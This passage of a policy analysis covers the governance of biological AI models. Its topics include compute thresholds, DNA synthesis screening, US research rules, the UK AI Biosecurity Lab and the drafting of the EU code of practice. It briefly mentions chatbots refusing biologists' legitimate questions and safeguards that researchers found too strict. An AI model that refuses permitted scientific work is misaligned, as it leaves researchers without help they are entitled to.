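Leaving data out of a model's training offers limited protection once the model is public. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of scientists and companies, reported in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that within weeks of Evo's release, outside researchers had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. A developer can prevent such retraining by keeping the weights private, but other scientists then can't check or improve the model.

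Scientists objected strongly when Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without releasing the code and limited users to ten jobs a day through its website. After an open letter from researchers, the company released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. Curtis and colleagues report that some scientists suspected DeepMind of using safety as an excuse to protect a commercial product. Developers of biological models therefore don't have a single position that one representative could present at a briefing.

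### The protein designers' own commitments

In March 2024, members of Rosetta Commons and the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design launched ten voluntary commitments. Rivera counts 186 signatories by April 2025. Among other things, they promised to order DNA only from companies that do synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order and who they are.

These promises fit the field better than those the White House negotiated with AI companies the year before. A protein designer usually has to order DNA to turn a design into a physical protein, so screening applies to small laboratories as well as large companies, regardless of how much compute they used. But the signatories are individual scientists and there are no penalties, so the commitments mainly bind people who already take the risk seriously.

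At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer isn't a hazard until somebody makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. Rivera accepts that this is largely true for now but expects models to become more reliable, so that fewer failures would slow a malicious user down. Rivera also thinks it is better to catch a dangerous design early than to rely on the last check before someone makes it.

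### The 2024 request for information

Developers of biological models got their most open chance to advise the government a year after Biden signed the order. On October 4, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked a broad range of experts for written advice on the safety of chemical and biological models, due by December 3 (NIST, 2024). The institute, which later became CAISI, was part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency.

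Curtis and colleagues replied with the support of the director of Rosetta Commons, after organising two discussions and a survey to collect members' views. Opinions varied widely on whether safety concerns ever justify restricting a protein design tool, but most respondents didn't believe the reasons developers had given so far. No respondent gave an example of testing a model for risk, although many may have been users of these tools rather than developers. Curtis and colleagues asked officials to consult scientists before imposing safeguards. They warned that small academic groups might be unable to run compulsory access controls, in which case nobody would get to use the model.

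EBRC suggested that officials define dangerous abilities and that experts review applications for public funding to build models likely to have them. This would cover university laboratories through a process they already know, but not privately funded companies.

Frontier labs also had input through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) acknowledged a focus on general AI and dealt mainly with how chatbots might interact with biological models. Among other things, the Forum wanted research on whether advanced general models could help people use a specialised tool for harm or get round its controls. This also matters to the developers of those tools, because a better chatbot could make an existing biological model riskier without any change to the model itself.

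The consultation gave specialists a chance to comment that they hadn't visibly had in 2023. But the threshold had already applied for a year, and the institute mostly asked how to test models and prevent misuse. The order ended seven weeks after the consultation closed, so it is hard to tell whether the replies would have changed the threshold.

### Is compute a sensible measure for biology?

Curtis and colleagues call compute "an especially flawed metric" for biological models, because a small model can be very good at one relevant task. The program GEMME is among the best at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and a typical laptop can train it in minutes. ProteinMPNN has outperformed many models with far more parameters.

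Rivera makes the point by comparing AlphaFold 3 with RFdiffusion, which used about 645 times less compute and fell far below the threshold. Yet RFdiffusion can design new proteins, which Rivera thinks could create greater hazards than predicting protein structures. Rivera's paper isn't entirely independent of the earlier submissions, since EBRC published it and Rivera interviewed two of the Rosetta Commons submission's authors.

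*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats a compute threshold as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Supporters of such thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. The 2023 order was consistent with this, because it required a report and did not ban models or require licenses. Some false alarms are acceptable if reporting takes little work, though it is a greater burden for a university group than for Google.

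Other measures are harder to apply before training begins. Rivera and EBRC would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do, but Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for measuring the risk of biological models. All the safety assessments they found had started after the main training ended. EBRC concedes that harmful abilities are hard to predict and that a precise public list of them could help someone with bad intentions.

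Curtis and colleagues accept that models trained on biological sequences have generally improved with scale, though there are exceptions. A compute threshold may therefore work tolerably well for large general models of proteins or DNA, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, but badly for small single-purpose tools.

Several experts would combine compute with other tests. The Johns Hopkins center wanted officials to examine a biological model if its developers claimed it had a worrying ability, if they had trained it on highly sensitive data, or if its training exceeded 10²³ operations. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed starting with models trained on biological data with very large amounts of compute, or with less compute on especially sensitive data. They gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of "very large", a thousand times the order's threshold for biological models. At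 that level, neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 would qualify on compute alone.

A test based on sensitive data looks like the most useful addition. It could cover models trained on dangerous material even if they are small, or are general models trained mostly on text. But officials would have to decide which data are sensitive, and information about a dangerous virus can also help scientists develop a vaccine. They would also need to know what a model was trained on, which many companies keep secret.

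Any fixed threshold would also need regular revision. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, most of the dozen or so models just below the threshold in 2023 would have had successors above it within about a year. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a later analysis by Villalobos and Atanasov with more data, found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. Depending on the growth rate, the same threshold could have caught dozens of university models or only a handful.

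### After January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty for both general and biological models. The Commerce Department hadn't finalised its proposed rule, and there seems to be no new federal duty to report the training of a biological model.

Even some biosecurity specialists did not ask the new administration to restore the reporting duty. When the administration requested ideas for its AI Action Plan, Carter and Teran (2025), in *Public Comment*, replied for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. They asked for research on safeguards for biological models, a stronger AI Safety Institute and better synthesis screening. They may have thought the duty was not worth saving, or that the administration would never restore a rule it had just abolished.

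Later measures cover biological models only in part. The June 2026 order provides for a test of cyber capabilities, and its voluntary reviews appear to exempt open models. California, New York and the European Union also use compute thresholds, but mainly for general-purpose AI. US federal biosecurity policy has turned to other steps, such as synthesis screening. An American institute that trained another model the size of Evo 2 today would probably not have to tell the federal government.

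## Biosecurity policy in Washington and London in 2026

In 2026 the American and British governments both worked on the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and both dealt closely with OpenAI. US officials heard from the company mainly in private briefings. The British government made OpenAI and Anthropic suppliers to a new public laboratory, which also has Basecamp Research, a developer of biological models, as a partner. Developers of such models are much harder to find in the American record, where they appear most clearly among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to regulate a different industry.

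### OpenAI's briefings in Washington

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, in April 2026 and lets only approved organisations use it. On May 29 the company launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, developers can use the model for free if they are working on defences such as disease surveillance, vaccines and outbreak forecasts.

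OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the plan before the launch. Buntz (2026) attributes this to OpenAI, speaking on background, and the Miami Herald also reports it. Neither report names the officials or includes what they asked. No developer of biological models is known to have taken part, though a company would be unlikely to invite other developers to a briefing on its own product.

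The briefing also had a commercial side, because the officials who needed to understand the model's risks worked for a potential customer. At the launch, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions, and Buntz reports that it was moving to add federal health agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal weapons and science laboratory, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software for screening DNA synthesis orders, among the first partners.

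Free use may help a public health team with a small budget. It also gives the team a reason to build its tools around one company's model, which could make switching expensive later. OpenAI started charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind on October 5, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (OpenAI, 2026).

The May briefing was one of many contacts. In July 2025, OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss biological defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story from the late summer of 2026, describes a more recent series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Its source, a person familiar with the meetings, asked for anonymity because the meetings were private.

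### The White House's missing specialists

Officials had fewer experts of their own to check what they were told. By the end of President Biden's term, up to 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity. Three former officials told the Post that the team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity.

The small, changing group that filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

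A specialist can ask a company how it tested a model and whether the participants were students or trained virologists, and is more likely to know which university laboratory to call for a second opinion. Without specialists, officials probably depend more on whoever offers a briefing. This is an inference, since the Post gives no example of officials accepting a doubtful claim from OpenAI.

A White House official rejected the criticism and said the Biden-era screening policy was inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it. The official did not answer questions about the staff cuts. The cuts may not fully explain the administration's delays. In May 2025, Trump ordered new policies on DNA orders and on risky pathogen research, and both were late. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who reviewed drafts of the research policy as a government contractor, told Reason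 (2025) there was no practical reason for missing the deadline.

### The June letter on synthetic DNA

On June 4, 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to Quartz (2026).

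The signers wanted companies that make DNA or sell machines for making it to check each requested sequence against known dangers, confirm that the customer is legitimate, and keep a record of the order. A customer can divide a dangerous sequence into pieces that each look harmless, so a check might miss it, but investigators could still use the records to trace the buyer afterwards.

The letter's signers call the evidence on present dangers from AI "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They worry more about the trend, because AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties.

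The Foundation for American Innovation's letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) had 69 signers in its first week, according to NSCEB (2026), a commission on biotechnology that Congress created. The list has grown since. The original signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Another eight of the original signers worked for companies that make DNA, four of them for Twist Bioscience.

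Developers of biological models signed too. David Baker, whose laboratory built RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, was among the first 69, and Hassabis's company makes AlphaFold. Eric Nguyen, who was first author of the paper on the original Evo model and now runs the start-up Radical Numerics, signed later. Nobody signed on behalf of the Arc Institute, Biohub or Basecamp Research. It is unclear whether Baker or Nguyen influenced the wording, since signing means only that they agreed with the final text.

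OpenAI's connections to the letter go beyond its chief executive's signature. Nine of the first 69 signers, or about one in eight, have ties to the company. Five work for OpenAI or its foundation, three co-founded Valthos or Red Queen Bio, biosecurity start-ups in which OpenAI has invested, and one is the chief scientist of Fourth Eon, OpenAI's Rosalind partner. Nine signers are too few to explain the letter's wide support, but their signatures are not independent of one another.

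### Why rivals agreed on screening

Three kinds of rule could make it harder to misuse AI in biology, and each puts the main duty on a different group.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Who else would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | DNA makers | Laboratories that order DNA |
| Limits on training data | Developers of biological models, and the databases they use | Scientists who rely on open data |
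| Limits on chatbots | Frontier labs | Biologists whose legitimate questions a chatbot refuses |

DNA screening costs a frontier lab almost nothing. It also protects the lab if its own safeguards fail, because a person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot usually still needs to buy DNA. Protein designers also have reason to support screening. Many promised in 2024 to buy only from companies that screen, and a compulsory check on physical DNA weakens the argument for restricting their software.

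A legal duty to screen orders could benefit the DNA makers that asked for it. The biggest already screen voluntarily, through a consortium they formed in 2009, and competitors that skip the checks can charge less. If screening adds $5 to a gene that would otherwise sell for $100, a law would make every seller pay that $5, so screening would no longer put a company at a price disadvantage. Companies that sell screening software, such as Fourth Eon, would also gain customers.

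*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum and also warns of regulatory capture. A screening law could go wrong, for example if only the largest DNA makers could afford the approved screening method. But the letter is poor evidence of capture, because its signers ask for a rule that would bind some of them, and the rule has a strong justification that doesn't depend on their profits.

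In the same month, Anthropic proposed rules for the AI industry itself. Frontier developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the proposal, which also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

### The July policy on dangerous research

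The White House issued its long-delayed research policy on July 20. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. It also ends federal funding for life-sciences research with foreign countries, institutions and individuals that the government considers a threat.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) leaves most work with biological models alone. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless one of the listed foreign countries or organisations takes part.

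The policy does not forbid a university group with a federal grant from training a model on virus genomes and designing a new virus on a computer. If the group then wants to make the virus, the lead scientist has to decide whether the result could be more dangerous than the original. If it could, a university committee with at least five life-sciences experts analyses the risks and benefits. An independent body then reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, before a federal agency can fund it. No agency can fund the experiment if it meets the definition of dangerous research.

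This line between designing and making suits developers of biological models, and it is close to the view of the protein designers who see no hazard in a design until somebody makes it. But no such developer is publicly known to have commented on the drafts. Nickels, a laboratory scientist and co-founder of Biosafety Now, did review them. That contract ended in August 2025, eleven months before the policy came out. Officials may have exempted computation because they wanted faster AI progress, or because a policy about funding experiments was a poor place to regulate software.

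Other scientists responded after the policy was published. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that its broad categories could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promises to work with the research community on guidance for applying the policy. Researchers can still influence details in that guidance, such as what evidence a scientist must give, but the main definitions are already in place.

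The policy also directs the White House science office to convene an interagency group on AI and biology. The text assigns the group only to "monitor advancements", so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates its role by describing it as a new oversight body. The policy does not specify how the group will get information from companies or whether outside developers can take part. The president's science advisers are also preparing a report for the Super Intelligence Force that covers biosecurity, so developers may have two places in Washington to make their case.

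### DNA screening becomes a condition of federal funding

The replacement for the Biden-era screening policy followed on November 5. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers and sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

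The letter's signers got part of what they wanted. They had asked for a law that would cover every customer, but a company that takes no federal money can still buy from an uncertified supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close this gap and argues that the text to do so already exists. The letter did not prompt the government to begin work on the policy, since Trump had ordered it more than a year earlier, but it may have helped to get the policy finished.

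Several experts who had signed the letter welcomed the November policy with reservations. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that suppliers need to check only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so a buyer might spread shorter orders across several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who had not signed, noted that the rules do not cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories.

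王 reports that the policy leaves the technical standards to NIST without enough funding. Developers of biological models could be most useful in writing these standards. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers described how they had used AI to redesign thousands of toxins on a computer in forms that existing screening software missed, and then patched the gaps. People who build protein design tools know better than most what such sequences look like. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places its duties on DNA suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on developers of design tools. A developer therefore has no legal reason to help write the standards, even though they may depend on what its tools can do.

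The people missing from such discussions may not work in AI. Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its first screening guidance, published in 2010. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the participants knew a lot about biology, security and the DNA industry. They became good at recognising dangerous sequences but did much less to work out customers' intentions. He would now also invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

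### Proposals to restrict biological data

A limit on training data would affect developers of biological models much more directly. Earlier in 2026, researchers from Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University proposed in *Science* restricting a narrow band of biological data according to its risk. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) explain in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the researchers worry most about data that connect a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades the immune system. The researchers also criticise developers for releasing biological models without basic safety assessments.

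A model trained on many genomes can learn what a plausible virus looks like, but it gets no direct information about which changes make a virus spread faster. If researchers measure how well a thousand variants spread and pair each result with its sequence, a model can learn to predict the effects of untested changes. Restricting this paired data could leave most sequence data open.

This makes the proposal far more precise than the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which treated training on harmless plant proteins the same as training on dangerous viruses. A developer of industrial enzymes might never notice the restriction, but it would hinder scientists who predict how influenza will evolve or which variants will escape a vaccine, because they need the same pairings for a beneficial purpose.

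The case for keeping biological data open is strong. Biologists have built much of their field, including the best-known protein models, on public databases, and closing parts of them could slow the search for treatments. A restriction would also do little about data already published, since anyone may have a copy. It would work mainly for data from future experiments, including large projects that produce data specifically for AI.

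Steph Guerra, who was lead author on a RAND report published in August, suggested a compromise to Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, in which governments could fund large new data projects but let only legitimate scientists use the most sensitive parts. It is hard to decide who counts as legitimate, and a start-up with six employees or a university group in a poorer country may lack the staff to prove that it qualifies.

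GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a similar condition. Users would need a biosafety certificate, or some other assurance that they work safely, before getting access to an AI model with high-risk biological abilities. The reason is that AI may bring more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into advanced biology, and accidents are more common than attacks. The proposal is sensible, but small laboratories would benefit only if they could get the certificate cheaply.

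The RAND team worries more about open tools and data from universities than about those from drug companies, which already keep much of theirs private. A rule based on that view would mostly affect academic and non-profit developers. Companies with their own data, which increasingly include frontier labs, could continue training. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. A frontier lab could therefore gain from data limits that hold back open competitors. There is no sign that any lab has lobbied for such limits for this reason, and Anthropic does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model.

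Biologists have also found that complaining to a company can get results faster than complaining to a government. Anthropic loosened its biological safeguards after researchers objected in the summer that they were too strict, according to the Post. Scientists who want federal data rules changed may wait years. But a company can change its safeguards without giving the public a chance to object.

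A Harvard project led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's former homeland security adviser, consulted more widely. The Belfer Center's August report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), draws on conversations with scholars, officials and people at AI and biotechnology companies, but does not name the companies. It makes separate recommendations for general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening. This separation is useful because a small group that publishes a protein model may be unable to follow a rule that works for a chatbot.

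The report still gives general models far more space. Its chapter on prevention has 19 pages on them, four on biological data and four on biological tools. Frontier labs publish long safety documents and many outside groups test their models, so there is more to discuss. But a congressional aide who relied on the report would find much less about the developers whom data rules would affect most.

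The same few specialists also recur in this debate. Endy signed the June letter, advised the Harvard project and commented on the November policy. Shankar Sundaram, who runs a biodefence programme at Lawrence Livermore that works with OpenAI, advised the project and contributed to its report. Neither role is improper, and few people have this expertise. But because of the overlap, three documents with long lists of names may contain fewer independent opinions than they appear to.

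### London's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government took a different approach and announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026. The lab will use AI to detect new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will work closely with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory.

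The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects but has said only that it "will look to provide" access to its Gemini and science models. Basecamp Research will share its biological models and expertise.

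Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share of the headline £300 million is not cash, and that the government has not named a director, a site or a start date. The government also hasn't said how many years its own money must last.

Credits can cost a company much less than their stated value. Suppose OpenAI spends 40p to provide a service it sells for £1. It would spend £40 million if the lab used all £100 million of credits, and £20 million if the lab used half. The lab might still receive exactly what it needs, because its scientists would otherwise have to buy the same service at the published price. But credits can't pay a virologist's salary or equip a laboratory.

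### Basecamp Research's place in the partnership

Basecamp Research is the only company among the lab's four named partners that works mainly in biology. It is based in London and trains models that help design proteins and medicines. To get training data, the company and its local partners collect samples of soil, water and other material in many countries, read the DNA of the microbes in them, and add the sequences to a private database. Basecamp makes agreements that let the countries and organisations providing the samples share in the income.

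This gives Basecamp different interests from a university group that trains on public data. Restrictions on public databases might make its private collection more valuable. A rule that limited data linking viruses to dangerous traits would probably not affect most of that collection, but a rule that covered all newly discovered microbes could damage its business. Basecamp can advise governments from its experience with biological models, but it cannot represent academic or open-weight developers.

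The Cabinet Office doesn't explain how it chose Basecamp or whether other British companies could have applied. Basecamp's role is to supply models and expertise, and the lab will not write regulations. The partnership gives Basecamp access that no comparable developer has visibly had in Washington, but it isn't evidence that the company has shaped a British rule.

### What a supplier gets that a briefing does not

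A supplier works with government for much longer than a briefing, which usually lasts an hour or two. If Anthropic's engineers help the lab's scientists every week, the engineers will learn which problems the health and defence agencies care about, what data those agencies hold and where current models disappoint them, while competitors would have to guess. Anthropic could use this knowledge to improve its product, which would help the lab, and to sell that product to other governments.

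Suppliers can also influence which research a lab chooses without asking for anything. Two-thirds of the announced support comes from the companies, mostly as credits for their own models. A director with plenty of credits and little cash might prefer a project that sends millions of questions to a language model over one that tests sewage for viruses, even if the sewage tests would find an outbreak sooner. After a few years, the lab's software might depend on models that only those companies can provide.

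British taxpayers get something in return, because the lab will have access to models it could not build itself and can compare products from rival companies. The public also knows who the partners are and roughly what each has promised, which is more than anybody outside the government knows about OpenAI's briefings in Washington.

The most obvious conflict of interest is that the lab may have to report that a supplier's AI model gave dangerous help. The government wants the lab to study biological risks that advances in AI create, and some of those risks may come from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which the lab uses. Having two competing suppliers reduces the pressure on the lab, because it could continue if one withdrew. A clear right to publish and a promise that credits do not depend on results would reduce it further.

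The lab will work with the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, to inform rules for medicines that AI helps to design. Basecamp and Google DeepMind, whose spin-off Isomorphic Labs develops drugs, both have a direct interest in those rules. Their knowledge would help the regulator, but they could also present the kinds of evidence they find easiest to produce as the norm. A small drug developer outside the partnership might then face a standard based on its competitors' methods. The MHRA could guard against this by holding an open consultation before it adopts anything the lab suggests.

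Access to data could be as valuable as access to officials, since the public bodies in the partnership may hold pathogen data that no company can buy. The announcement does not say whether partners can see this data or train models on it. If Britain later adopted a tiered system like the one proposed in *Science*, companies that had already worked with the lab might be among the first to qualify for the restricted level.

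The government plans a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and the third sector but has not yet named its members. Including a university protein laboratory and a developer of open biological models would add interests that the four company partners do not represent. Members with a stake in a supplier could declare it and stay out of decisions about that company's models. The lab could also publish how many credits it uses each year, so outsiders could see how much the companies' £200 million was really worth.

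## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union opened the drafting of its AI rules to far more people than the US or British government did in any of the earlier cases. Between September 2024 and July 2025, about 1,000 participants could comment on a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. But those companies also met separately with the code's drafters, and campaigners complained that the companies used this access to weaken the code.

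### What the code is for

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. These companies, which the Act calls providers, must document their models, follow a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models, including open ones, must also assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

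The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and the code sets out practical ways to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other companies have to show it some other way. The Commission also uses the code to judge those other ways, so the code's wording affects companies that never signed.

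### Ten months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to write the code. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and company governance.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000, from industry, civil society and universities. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, counts nearly 400 organisations. Both figures may be right, because an organisation could send several people.

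The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants could send written comments on each. By comparison, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are known to have commented on the White House's secret framework in 2026.

The live meetings were much less open. Participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to a speaker only with emojis. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before officials had shared the document under discussion.

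Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council had trouble even finding allies. She asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

### The providers' workshops

Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, which implies that a little over 30 organisations had this access. Among the US companies were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Mistral and the Finnish developer Silo AI. Smaller and open-weight developers therefore had access that they mostly lacked at the White House in August 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory names no developer of biological models among those invited.

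The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources said they never received the minutes either, although officials had promised to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said everyone had an equal chance to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is true of the written comments but hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend.

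A better defence of the workshops is that providers know whether a proposed test is possible, and a voluntary code would achieve little if none of them signed it. The Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Commission included civil society when it did not have to. The missing minutes are harder to defend. If a company told the chairs that a measure was unworkable, a university researcher who disagreed had no way of knowing there was a claim to rebut.

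Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. The ratio was about ten to one, based on the figures above, but most of the other participants spent the meetings voting on questions.

Corporate Europe Observatory's report is not a neutral account, because the group campaigns against corporate lobbying and several of its sources are anonymous. But Regnier did not dispute that the workshops took place. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati also accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

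### The consultants

The two campaign groups also complained about the firms that helped the AI Office run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

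Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications but also reviewed or summarised written comments. The work on comments matters more because there were so many that drafters may have read only the summaries, though there is no evidence that the consultants slanted them.

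Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. It is unclear how the Ombudsman dealt with the complaint.

### What changed between the drafts

The drafts are public and some of the companies' lobbying papers leaked, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what the experts wrote.

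| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional in most cases | Not on the compulsory list |
| Training data obtained from others | Copyright checks on the data | "Reasonable efforts" to get information about it | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

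Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing the risk of discrimination become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated, though they could also have copied the sentence from a trade association. The third draft made this change. Civil society groups had argued for strong protection of fundamental rights, so the experts who wrote the draft knew of both positions.

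This is better evidence of influence than any of the Washington meetings, but it doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The experts may have had a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. On that reading, discrimination belongs under other parts of the Act, such as its rules for AI used in hiring.

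The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament had helped to write. The final code requires signers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have a good deal of discretion over which ones they identify.

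On copyright, Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making them show they had complied. Authors and publishers wanted stricter rules, including a list of every work used in training. The third draft moved towards the companies on both copyright measures in the table. The final code helped the companies further by dropping the measure on data obtained from others, but went against them by becoming stricter about infringing output.

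A person at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" the fight over copyright. The final code requires independent outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. It is unclear who asked for these exceptions. The second could become a large loophole if "qualified" stays vague. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what the term should mean, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

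The final code also lets small companies comply in simpler ways, and they may be exempt from some reporting. The drafters had already made proportionality to a provider's size a principle in the first draft. Few companies benefit from this in the safety chapter, because small developers can rarely afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations.

Companies also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and Google hinted that it might do the same. One civil society representative thought the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them. The US government added to the pressure in April 2025 with a letter opposing the code.

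One complaint about the final text is still unresolved. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy they use to develop models, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. When a member of the European Parliament objected, the Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, and *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes her request that the Commission explain this position. If the Commission is right, a mistake or concession in one sentence of the code is very hard to correct once the experts have finished.

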